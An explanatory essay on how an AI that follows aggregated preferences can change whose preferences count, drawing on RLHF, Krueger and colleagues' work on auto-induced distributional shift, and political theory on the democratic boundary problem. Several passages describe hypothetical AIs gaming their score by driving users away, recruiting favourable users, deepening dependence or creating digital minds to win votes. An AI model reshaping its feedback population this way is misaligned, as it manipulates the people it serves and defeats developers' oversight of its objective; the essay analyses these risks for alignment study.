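# Whose preferences should an AI follow when it can change who is counted?

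## How an AI can change the population it learns from

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act as people intend. Under many proposals for solving it, an AI would follow the combined preferences of some population, such as its users or all of humanity. This assumes a settled list of people whose preferences count. If the AI's own actions can drive people away, attract others or create new minds, the AI can change whose preferences count, and therefore what it ought to do. Political theorists call the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision the demos. They have argued since about 1970 over who belongs to it, and governments have tampered with electorates for much longer.

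Suppose a service can run only one plan, and 60 of its 100 users want plan B while 40 want plan A. An AI that follows their combined preferences picks B, which satisfies 60% of them. If 50 of the B-supporters then leave, 40 of the remaining 50 users want A, so the AI switches to A, which satisfies 80% of them. The satisfaction rate has risen by 20 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their mind and the number of satisfied users has dropped from 60 to 40.

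An AI scored on the average can therefore raise its score by excluding people. It doesn't even have to switch plans. If the 40 A-supporters leave instead, plan B satisfies everyone who remains. Scoring the AI on the total number of satisfied people removes this incentive, because a departure never adds a satisfied person, but it creates an incentive to recruit. If 30 newcomers who want A join, plan A satisfies 70 people, up from the 60 that plan B satisfied before they came.

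| Who counts | Want A | Want B | Winning plan | People satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | 40 | 60 | B | 60 | 60% |
| Those present after 50 B-supporters leave | 40 | 10 | A | 40 | 80% |
| Those present after 30 A-supporters join | 70 | 60 | A | 70 | 54% |
| A roll fixed at the original 100, in either case | 40 | 60 | B | 60 | 60% |

The last row shows a fixed roll, which is a list of members set on a given date and not changed when people later arrive or leave. The result is B in both cases, and the 30 newcomers get no say, however long they stay.

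### How a model learns from preferences

Companies train chatbots by a method that resembles the 100-user service. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Human annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The feedback population is the people whose ratings, choices or answers go into this process.

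The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to another response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If 60% of annotators prefer plan B, its reward must exceed plan A's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After the 50 departures, 80% prefer plan A, so its reward must exceed plan B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

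The last training step can magnify such gaps. In the ideal case, it gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. Suppose β is 5 and the model starts out equally likely to choose either plan. It then picks B about 88% of the time if trained on the original 100 users, but picks A about 99.9% of the time if trained on the 50 who remain.

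When annotators disagree about values, training a reward model on their preferences amounts to holding a vote. Engineers commonly overlook this because they read the reward as an estimate of how good a response is and treat disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no limits on the form of the reward, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With only two plans on offer, a plan's score is the share of annotators who prefer it, so a reward model trained on the service's users ranks the plans as a majority vote among the users who gave feedback would.

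An AI can change the population it learns from when developers release it, collect new feedback from whoever is still using it, and train it again. A single round of training on a finished set of comparisons gives it no way to affect the people who supplied them.

### Three choices that come before the count

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to AI and identifies three choices that any AI system that uses it requires: standing, or who counts as a member; measurement, or how to find out what each member values; and aggregation, or how to combine those values into one decision.

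Baum illustrates standing, the question of whose preferences count, with a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Fast driving saves the occupants time but leaves everyone else with less energy and dirtier air. Even if the car learns the occupants' preferences perfectly and weighs them fairly against one another, it will still pollute too much because it doesn't count the preferences of people outside it.

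The aggregation rule can also change the outcome, even when nobody disputes who the voters are or what they want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices, elects A. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and ignores the narrowest majority if the majorities form a cycle, elects B.

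A better aggregation rule would not solve the problem with the 100 users. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule under which the model's behaviour reflects each group's share of the population, rather than only the majority's preference. At full proportionality, the service would choose B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. This treats the minority better than majority rule does, but when 50 B-supporters leave, the service would choose B 20% of the time and A 80%. Each departure changes the AI's behaviour, whereas under majority rule the first 19 would have made no difference.

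Designers cannot have the system settle these choices by following the population's preferences, because those preferences are undefined until someone has decided who belongs to the population, how to ask them and how to combine their answers. Baum compares this to women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A system can revise its rules later, but its initial rules determine how it does so.

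### The boundary problem

Part of this difficulty is deciding who has standing. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the demos. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great writers on democracy had almost totally neglected it. Frederick Whelan gave the problem its usual name in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it.

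The reason is that a vote on who may vote needs an electorate of its own. If the group picks that electorate by an earlier vote, the earlier vote needs an electorate too, and so on in an infinite regress. At some point people must start with a list that no vote has approved. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, concludes that a bounded democracy cannot be democratic "all the way down".

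If people vote for whichever roll gives them the plan they want, a vote on membership can settle little in the 100-user service, because each group approves its own roll. The original 100 vote 60 to 40 to keep counting the 50 who left, while the 50 who remain vote 40 to 10 against counting them. Similarly, the original users vote 60 to 40 against counting the newcomers, while the enlarged group of 130 votes 70 to 60 to count them.

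Some real disputes are about who should be counted. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Northern Ireland. An old-school Unionist would want a referendum on its future to be held across the United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist regards those borders as a kind of gerrymandering. Both may be sincere democrats, and counting the ballots more carefully would not bring them closer to agreement. Similarly, only city residents could vote in Stockholm's local referendum on charging cars to enter the city, and many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

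The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that every people must define itself, and that outsiders who dislike the result should not call it undemocratic. Robert Dahl replied that this view would arguably make Britain democratic in the late 1700s, when about 5% of adults had the vote. Schumpeter's view would also excuse any AI that changed the population it learns from, because whatever population it ended up with would count as the right one.

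Others think Whelan gave up too early. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the circle is vicious only if democracy is nothing but a procedure. If people value the procedure because it treats them as equals, equality can help settle who should take part. Arrhenius likewise separates democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method of deciding, and looks to the ideal for guidance on who should use the method. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues more skeptically that no single principle picks out the right people for every kind of decision.

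A vote cannot settle who counts as a member, because holding the vote already assumes an answer, but an argument might. Somebody therefore has to give the AI a rule for who has standing and how people gain or lose it, and defend that rule on grounds other than its popularity with the people it admits. A state can often leave this question alone for decades, but in a service with open sign-up it arises whenever someone joins or leaves.

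### New people or new preferences

So far, users have joined or left the population, but their preferences have stayed the same. This is composition change. In preference change, the same users stay but come to want different things. If 25 of the 60 B-supporters are persuaded to support A, the same 100 people favour A by 65 to 35. A fixed roll doesn't protect against this, because everyone on it is still present and has honestly given a new answer.

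*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same distinction in machine learning terms, using news as an example. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may change who its readers are by attracting people with extreme views and putting off moderates. A false story can also change the readers themselves, because exposure to it can make it seem more accurate to them.

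Most worry about AI influence has concerned changes in people's preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on AI manipulation and notes that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for preference change, measured by comparing how a person's preferences develop under the AI with how they would have developed under some baseline. The budget caps both the total shift and the size of any single step. Applied person by person, such a budget would miss the mass departure from the 100-user service. No individual's preferences change, so the measured shift is zero even though the plan changes from B to A.

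Developers can also mistake a change in who uses a system for a change in what its users want. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares daily samples of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, taken over six months of 2024, to the full histories of about 12,000 users. In the daily samples, simple fact-finding fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These trends came mostly from new users who differed from the early adopters, rather than from people learning to use the chatbot for harder work. Individual habits hardly changed, and the changes in the population were about three times as large as those within users. The comparison gives no evidence that Copilot's own behaviour selected the new users, but anyone who retrained a model on the daily samples would have fitted it to a new population while believing that the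 existing users' preferences had changed.

### On purpose or as a side effect

An AI may change the population it learns from by accident, or because doing so raises its score. The second case requires no plan or intention, only that training favours the behaviour for its effect on the score. Krueger and colleagues define terms that make the difference between the two cases testable. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given ample capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A system pursues an incentive when it behaves that way.

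Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender shows both kinds of change. The program predicts which article a user will click on. Users whose type has little interest in the top article become less likely to return, and every article shown raises interest in its topic. The researchers built the simulation so that the user base would drift as a side effect, and it typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. They then ran 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster, and the user base changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with this selection changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The scoring rule stayed the same, but selection over a longer period revealed an incentive that step-by-step training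 had kept hidden, because a recommender could now benefit from its earlier effects on its audience. The simulation is very simple and is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere, but it does show that a developer can introduce the incentive without meaning to.

A person can also change the population deliberately to influence an AI. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) lists manipulations ranging from loaded questions to genocide. In one hypothetical case, someone kills the supporters of every rival ethical view. An AI instructed to follow the values of everyone now alive would then be following its instructions correctly if it adopted the killer's view.

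An AI can also change its population as a side effect, without aiming to. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) and *Stay or Stray* (2026) both model platforms where badly served users leave and the system keeps learning from those who stay. Hiding the incentive to change the population does not help in these cases, because a system with no incentive to change the population does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve it. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about preferences. The service with 100 users could lose its 50 B-supporters because of a clumsy sign-in page, and the next round of training would still favour A.

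## The case for counting everyone affected

One answer to the boundary problem is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Robert Dahl stated a version in 1970, but the idea is much older. Warren, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), traces it to the Roman private law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

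Arrhenius supports the principle with an imaginary referendum. The United States plans to test nuclear weapons in the open air. Fallout from a test in Nevada would harm only Americans, while wind would carry fallout from a test near the southern border over Mexicans alone. Americans vote overwhelmingly to test near the border. If the demos is the population of the United States, this vote has no democratic flaw. The Barsebäck nuclear plant on Sweden's south coast is a real case. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant, but only Swedes had democratic control over where it was built, how it was run and when it closed.

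People want a vote partly to stop others from making decisions that harm them, and living across a border doesn't reduce the harm. The self-driving car in Baum's example has the same fault as the referendum. It learns only from its occupants, so it pollutes too much.

### From neighbours to the whole world

The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this reasoning. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he starts from the fact that no vote can choose the first electorate, so it has to be chosen on some principle. Most states use territory or nationality, which are reasonable choices only because neighbours and compatriots usually have a large effect on one another's lives. In a later chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin calls physical closeness a proxy for how often, deeply, widely and certainly people interact. Trade, war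 and pollution now affect people so far away that closeness is a poor proxy, so he would define the electorate directly by whose interests are affected.

Goodin also prefers counting everyone affected to the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision binds or coerces. A national fishing quota binds only that country's boats, but it also affects foreign fishermen.

"Affected" is hard to define. The natural reading covers people whose lives actually change because of the decision, but who they are depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes. Suppose a waste dump must go beside either a northern or a southern village, and it harms only the village that gets it. If it goes north, only northerners are affected, so only they should have voted, and they would have sent it south. The same problem arises in reverse if it goes south, so neither village is the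 right electorate for the decision it would make. If the choice were instead where to put a clinic that helps only the village that gets it, each village would vote for a clinic of its own and would then be the only one affected, so either would be the right electorate for its own decision.

If an AI counted only the people its decision actually affected, whichever group it chose to serve would turn out to be the group that should have decided, as with the council and the clinic.

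Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any of the possible decisions would affect, so both villages vote. But someone has to draw up the list of possible decisions, and the choice of what to include affects people too. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains why the electorate then grows without limit. Any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so almost anyone might gain from a proposal that nobody has made yet. Goodin accepts that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have a say in almost every decision, wherever it was made.

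Goodin sees no harm in including too many people, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz considers a case with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones. Random votes would not cancel exactly in this case. If a million people vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. Even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would lose about one time in six. Lagerspetz's own objection is that people don't vote at random on matters that don't concern them. They follow old prejudices or their views about how their neighbours should live. If Goodin were right, joining a larger electorate could never hurt a minority, so no minority would have a reason to want autonomy.

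Goodin knows that a world electorate for everything is impossible. Goodin's 2007 article proposes international law as a fallback, which could make states compensate the outsiders they affect. The 2024 chapter proposes a tier of government above the state. It would handle only matters that cross borders, and everyone it covered would have one vote.

### Counting what is at stake

Arrhenius agrees that both villages should vote on the dump but rejects the inference that the whole world should therefore vote. On Arrhenius's account, a decision affects you if the options differ in value for you. The philosopher David Miller had objected that if one policy would harm a group and the other would leave it alone, we can't know whether to include the group until we know the outcome. Arrhenius replies with an example in which policy 1 gives group X 10 units and takes 10 from group Y, while policy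 2 gives X 5 units and leaves Y at zero. The options differ by 10 units for Y, twice as much as for X, whichever policy wins. Y therefore has a claim to a vote even if policy 2 wins and Y ends up where it began.

People don't count if they would have a stake only under a different list of options. When it is uncertain whether someone has a stake, Arrhenius suggests scaling their influence to the probability that they do, which would leave most people with little or no say in most decisions. He treats who has a stake as a question for theory and evidence, so answering it doesn't require an earlier vote, as Frederick Whelan had argued it would. Arrhenius points out that no utilitarian would settle what well-being is by applying the utilitarian principle.

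This breaks the circle by taking the list of options as given. Goodin's point about the agenda still stands, because whoever writes the list determines who has a stake. Arrhenius says that a full theory must cover influence over the agenda, but leaves that theory for later. The gap matters more with an AI than with a parliament, where many people can put forward proposals. An AI that draws up its own options, estimates who has a stake in them and consults those people has chosen its own electorate.

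### Weighting each say by the stake

If having a stake in a decision entitles someone to vote on it, the size of the stake presumably matters too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Someone with no stake gets no power, so the same rule determines both who votes and how much each vote counts. Their argument is partly about respect. Equal votes are a poor way of treating people as equals if they let a large group with little to lose impose a heavy loss on a small one.

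They also prove a theorem. Let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be an increasing function that flattens out at higher levels, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between x and y, person i's vote has the weight |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) over all voters is larger than the sum of f(I_i(y)).

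In the proof, the votes for x add up to everything its supporters would gain from x over y, and the votes for y add up to everything the others would lose, so x wins if the gains are larger. Since each option has a single total, majorities can no longer form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The weights must be recalculated for every pair of options, because someone may care a great deal about A against B and hardly at all about B against C.

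In the service with 100 users, suppose the choice of plan matters twice as much to each A-supporter as to each B-supporter. The votes of the 40 A-supporters then count as 80 against the B-supporters' 60, and plan A wins.

Unequal votes have a bad history. Lagerspetz recounts that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid and let each class choose a third of the electors, so the top two classes, with 13 to 20% of adult men, could dominate its politics. Defenders of these systems argued that public decisions affected the rich more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing instead of money, and their function f can favour the poor as strongly as one likes. Lagerspetz's deeper objection is that politics is largely a dispute over whose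 interests are at stake, how large the stakes are and how to balance them fairly. Those questions have to be answered before votes can be weighted.

Goodin adds that people who report their own stakes will exaggerate them. Goodin would rather give everyone one vote across a range of issues wide enough for differences in stakes to even out. Warren doubts that any public would accept unequal votes, because people treat the equal vote as a sign of equal worth. Warren would keep votes equal and let people express their stakes in other ways, such as organising, protesting, going to court or joining a parent-teacher association.

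### A vote or a hearing

Many critics agree that affected people matter but deny that this earns them a vote. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. *Who Should Decide?* adds the case of a university hiring a lecturer. The candidates have the most at stake, but it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. On this view, being affected bears more on how to decide than on who decides. It doesn't always bear even on how to decide, since a committee that chose the candidate who most needed the job would be doing its work badly.

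Arrhenius replies that a say need not be a vote. The woman should have a veto over her own marriage, and the suitors have their say when they send flowers and plead their case. This answers Nozick but makes the principle less informative, because its defenders can describe almost any accepted division of power as matching influence to stakes. Lagerspetz settles for a weaker principle, under which being affected gives someone a right to be heard, to complain or to appeal. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five reasons why being affected might give someone a right to take part (protecting interests, self-government, welfare, equal relations and fairness) and rejects them all.

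An official can take account of people who have no vote, but an AI that follows only the preferences it counts gives no weight to anyone else. Being left out therefore matters more with such an AI than with an official. People outside the group get consideration only if they are counted too or if the developers add a separate rule to protect them.

Even the principle's supporters have trouble defining "affected". Someone may be so disgusted by what a neighbour reads or does in bed that their well-being suffers. Arrhenius denies that this gives them any power over the neighbour, so "affected" cannot just mean a change in well-being, and nobody has yet worked out a better definition. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower test that counts everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity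 to take. Applied to an AI, this test would enlarge the demos every time the system became more capable.

The remaining objection is that a global demos is unworkable. Arrhenius treats the principle as an ideal for comparing arrangements, so giving Danes some voice on Barsebäck is better than giving them none. Lagerspetz doubts that the ideal can guide us once we fall short of it. If all of humanity ought to decide something but can't, a national vote isn't necessarily closer to the ideal than a local one, because whatever rules out the global vote may also count against the national one. Warren would set up separate bodies for problems such as climate change, trade and migration, each answering to the people it affects. That is more practical, but someone must still decide which body handles which problem.

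### People who exist because of the decision

Everyone considered so far would exist whichever way the decision went, but that isn't true of people in the distant future. Woollard's *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* illustrates the difficulty with pollution, which seems likely to bring disease, scarcity and war to later generations. Cleaner policies would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who will live on the polluted earth would never have existed under those policies. Our pollution therefore does not make them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this non-identity problem famous, thought it plausible that three centuries after a community chose between two policies, it would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy it chose. Clare Heyward asked in 2008 whether, given this problem, the all-affected principle can include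 future people at all.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), argues that the principle doesn't make the impossible demand that distant future people take part in major political decisions, because those decisions don't affect them in the ordinary sense. Some future people will exist whatever we decide, but a few generations after a major political decision there are hardly any of them. Others will exist only because of the decision, so no alternative could have made their lives better. Still others will never exist, and it is hard to see how failing to create someone affects them. Carter, in *Can We Harm Future People?* (2001), objects that the argument works only if we don't view moral agents as individuals. Tännsjö concedes that one person could hide a can of poisoned food that kills someone generations later, but thinks such cases matter little in politics.

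This saves the principle but has an implication that is hard to accept. On Tännsjö's account, we do not affect people by creating them, even if their lives are miserable. Creating them may still be wrong, but we have to explain why without appealing to their interests.

Tännsjö also considers the opposite view, on which existence can benefit a person and possible people have representatives. Suppose policy A would lead to 10 billion very happy people, and policy B to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. B wins if each person gets one vote, but A wins if votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain. If a very happy life is worth 80 units more than no life, and a life barely worth living is worth 1 unit more, policy A gets 800 billion votes. Any policy that created more than 800 billion barely worthwhile lives would then beat it. Parfit called this kind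 of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö is willing to accept it in ethics but finds the voting scheme too fanciful. For decisions about the distant future, Tännsjö thinks present voters should look for the morally right answer instead of trying to add up everyone's interests.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would count the interests of future generations and make the present electorate their trustee. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, argue that whom to include depends on why democracy is valuable. If its value lies in discussion among equals, people who don't exist can add nothing to it. But if its value lies in a fair distribution, and we owe something to later generations, there is a case for including them.

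Suppose an AI could create digital minds, which run on computers and might have interests of their own. If possible people had votes, the AI could win any vote by proposing a large enough population that would benefit from its plan, without having to create anyone first.

### The 100 users, decision by decision

The service's users and newcomers exist whatever the AI does, unlike Parfit's future people. Under the all-affected principle, who gets a vote changes with each decision about them, assuming that everyone foresees which plan will follow.

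| Decision | Who has a stake | Result with one vote each |
|---|---|---|
| Make a change that drives out 50 B-supporters and leads to plan A | The original 100 | Rejected, 60 to 40 |
| Choose a plan after they leave, if neither plan would bring them back | The remaining 50 | Plan A, 40 to 10 |
| Choose a plan after they leave, if plan B would bring them back | The original 100 | Plan B, 60 to 40 |
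| Admit 30 newcomers who want A, which leads to plan A | The original 100 and the 30 newcomers | Accepted, 70 to 60 |

The principle protects people best when the AI might drive them out. Weighting votes by how much each person stands to gain or lose strengthens this protection. If a user's preferred plan is worth 10 units, the other plan 6 and no service 0, the 50 who would have to leave stand to lose 10 each and the other 10 B-supporters 4 each, for a weighted vote of 540 against the change and 160 for it. But this protects the 50 only if someone notices that the change would drive them out. When they would leave because of a clumsy sign-in page, the choice appears to be between two page designs, and an AI that overlooks the departures won't count what those users would lose.

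People who have been driven away count only if later decisions still affect them. An AI that drives people away for good therefore faces less opposition afterwards than one that leaves them able to return. Always including readmission among the options would restore their stake, but this protection would then depend on who controls the options.

Leaving is also a weak form of protest here, because a service that learns only from the users who remain moves further from what the departed users wanted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that the power to leave can sometimes stand in for a vote, as it does for consumers in a market that works well. In such a market, a shop that loses customers has a reason to win them back.

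The principle offers no comparable protection against recruitment. The original users would vote 60 to 40 to keep the newcomers out, but the newcomers have a stake in joining, and their votes reverse the result. The same goes for anyone else who would benefit from joining. An AI that wants plan A can look for people who would gain from it, offer them the service and count them.

If votes are weighted by how much the choice matters to each voter, an AI can change the result without adding or removing voters or changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60 people prefer plan B and 40 prefer plan A. If the choice matters equally to everyone, B wins 60 to 40. But if the AI makes A's supporters rely on the service so heavily that the choice matters twice as much to them, A wins 80 to 60.

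If the AI creates 30 new users instead of recruiting them, the result depends on whether it asks first. On Tännsjö's view, the new users have no stake in being created, so only the original 100 vote, and they reject creating them by 60 to 40. If the AI creates them without asking, the new users have a stake in every later choice of plan, and A wins by 70 to 60.

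## The case for counting everyone who is governed

The all-subjected principle holds that anyone who exercises power over a person must justify it to that person. Because the principle is based on power rather than harm, foreign crews get no say in a national fishing quota if the quota binds only that country's boats.

Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, grounds this demand in personal autonomy. He borrows Joseph Raz's account, in which people run their own lives only if they can form and pursue plans, have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and are independent, meaning that nobody controls them by coercion or manipulation. Coercion may leave the first two conditions intact, but it always damages independence. For example, a slave with a generous master may have plenty of good options but is still subject to the master's power.

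Liberals and democrats draw different conclusions from this. In Abizadeh's terms, liberalism requires that the laws be justifiable to each person living under them, while democracy requires those people to take part in making them. An enlightened autocrat with perfectly fair laws would pass the liberal test and fail the democratic one, and so would an AI that worked out fair laws without asking anyone.

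The argument also gives a reason to keep some people out of the electorate. Robert Dahl thought it unfair for people to impose laws on others that they don't have to obey themselves. Goodin sees no harm in an electorate that is too large, but on Dahl's view, outsiders wrong the people who have to live under a law when they vote on it.

### Bound by law or exposed to force

In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) separates two readings of "subjected". On the legal reading, people should have a say in a decision if and only if it legally binds them. On the coercion reading, they should have a say if and only if the state that carries out the decision exposes them to coercion. Both readings include foreigners living in the country but seem to leave out those living abroad.

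That appearance is partly misleading, because many states claim that some of their laws apply to everyone on earth. Goodin concludes that the legal reading, too, would give the whole world a vote. Andrić accepts that everyone should have a say in laws that bind everyone, but replies that a state can avoid this by not making such laws. That wouldn't be enough under Goodin's own version of the all-affected principle, which also counts people affected by laws that the state could have made and didn't.

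In *The Boundaries of Democracy*, the political scientist Ludvig Beckman (2023) argues that people are subject to a body when it claims the right to regulate their conduct and is the kind of body that could have that right. He rejects force as the test. Terrorists who threaten to set off a bomb give everyone a reason to run, but nobody thinks people have a duty to obey them. A stamp club that moves its meetings to Tuesdays has no force behind it, yet it tells its members what they ought to do. Beckman's criterion covers corporations, unions and chess federations as well as states, so it could cover the companies that run AI systems.

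### Do borders govern the people outside them?

Abizadeh's best-known argument applies the principle to border controls. A state must justify its coercion to everyone subject to it. Border controls subject foreigners to coercion through guards, fences, detention and deportation, so foreigners should have a say in border policy.

The argument depends heavily on the difference between being subject to coercion and being coerced. On Abizadeh's definition, a threat of physical force subjects people to coercion if it is meant to give them a reason to comply, they believe it, and they would be worse off if it were carried out than if they complied. The threat doesn't have to change what they do. A law against murder therefore subjects peaceful people to coercion as well as would-be murderers. By the same reasoning, American border law subjects Mexicans and Zambians to coercion whether guards stop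 them, fear of punishment deters them, they cross undetected, or they never wanted to go.

Abizadeh concludes that the demos has no natural limit, because drawing a boundary always exercises power over the people it leaves out by denying them a say. To show the effect on outsiders, he imagines a world with two states and five groups of equal size. Groups A and B want to live only with each other, D and E want to live only with each other, and C wants to join D and E. If C joins D and E, then A, B and C get what they want. If D and E may shut C out, C has to live with A and B, and only D and E get what they want.

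This need not mean a world referendum on every border, since states could share control with foreigners or receive it from a body in which foreigners take part. Foreigners who need to enter to have a decent range of options would get more say than those with little need to enter, and citizens might get the most. Abizadeh also considers five arguments for having borders and finds that only one can support letting a group close its borders unilaterally: a minority may need that power to avoid being swamped by newcomers.

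David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something rather than coerce them. Coercion makes someone do a particular thing, whereas prevention rules out one thing and leaves other options open, so prevention need not undermine autonomy or entitle anyone to a vote. If Jane says she won't join Peter for dinner at one Thai restaurant, he can still eat with her elsewhere. As Mendoza presents the distinction in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020), it covers remaining in a country as well as entering it, so a state could describe deporting a resident as mere prevention.

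Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill Peter if he goes to the restaurant. He still has plenty of other places to eat, but she is plainly coercing him. A happy servant who doesn't want to leave is also subject to coercion if her master would beat her for trying. Laws against murder also rule out one act and leave everything else open, so Miller's distinction would exempt them, and perhaps most other laws, from democratic control. *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024) adds that theories of gentle border control ignore how states enforce their borders, as when the United States separated migrant children from their families in 2018.

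Abizadeh's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but a different objection weakens his conclusion more. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James agrees that border laws are coercive but denies that everyone is subject to them. James lives in a town with a maximum-security prison and isn't subject to its guards when he cycles past. He would become subject to them if a court sent him there or if he applied to visit. Similarly, people become subject to a border law once they take steps to cross the border, such as applying for a visa. This limit sensibly leaves out the Zambian who never thought of leaving home, but a government can't use it to leave out residents it wants to expel, because they are already subject to its laws.

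### Copied laws and passing tourists

Andrić argues that both readings still include the wrong people. In his example, a country called Bureaucracia has detailed traffic laws. Its neighbour Lazyland, to save trouble, passes a law that Bureaucracia's traffic laws apply in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia now plans to vote on a speed limit that most Lazylanders oppose. The speed limit would legally bind them, so the legal reading gives them a vote. Andrić thinks this is clearly wrong, because Bureaucracians are governing themselves and Lazylanders can repeal their own law whenever they like.

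This case does not refute the coercion reading, because Bureaucracia's police have no power in Lazyland. Andrić therefore adds an agreement under which Bureaucracian officers patrol Lazyland's highways and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia now coerces Lazylanders, so the coercion reading also gives them a vote on Bureaucracia's speed limit. Giving them that vote is still wrong, because they asked for the patrols.

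If being bound by rules were enough to earn a vote on them, outsiders could join any electorate by adopting its rules. This would leave electorates open to manipulation. A rival group could agree to follow an AI's decisions in order to outvote the people already living under them. The AI could also look for willing followers whose preferences suited it.

A natural repair is to count only people who are normally subject to a state's decisions, but this wrongly excludes some people and wrongly includes others. Lazylanders would no longer get a vote in Bureaucracia, because they are normally subject to Lazyland. But if Bureaucracia declared, without being asked, that its traffic laws apply in Lazyland, and sent police to enforce them, Lazylanders would get no say in an obvious case of foreign rule. The repair would also let citizens of a federation's member state vote on a federal law that exempts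 their state.

Tourists are also a problem for the principle. A visitor who is in a country on election day must obey its laws and faces its police, so on both readings the visitor should get a vote. Andrić doesn't count this against the principle. The all-affected principle has the same problem, since the country's decisions affect tourists too. There is also some case for giving tourists a vote, because the country does govern them for a while.

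James offers a way to exclude tourists without excluding settled foreigners. He argues that a state owes a democratic say only to people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Tourists choose to come and will soon leave, so their consent is enough. Refugees at the border have little choice, and the state owes them reasons that treat them as free and equal, but not a vote. Immigrants who stay should have a vote, because they form ties that make it hard to leave. The unrequested police patrols are a problem for this account too, if they last only a week.

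In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Bowman (2022) introduces a later paper in which Andrić defends the principle by arguing that democracy simply means self-government. Still, the counterexamples show that neither law nor force alone captures what it is to govern someone. It also matters how people came under a rule and whether they can escape it.

### Votes for some and protection for others

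The political scientist Eva Erman thinks the all-affected and all-subjected principles serve different purposes and can both be right. In a lecture reported by the Center for Critical Democracy Studies' *Demos21* (2021), she links the all-affected principle to procedural fairness, which requires decision-makers to publicly protect the fundamental interests of everyone whom a decision significantly affects. She links the all-subjected principle to political autonomy, which requires that people subject to coercive decisions, who may be a different group, have a say in making them.

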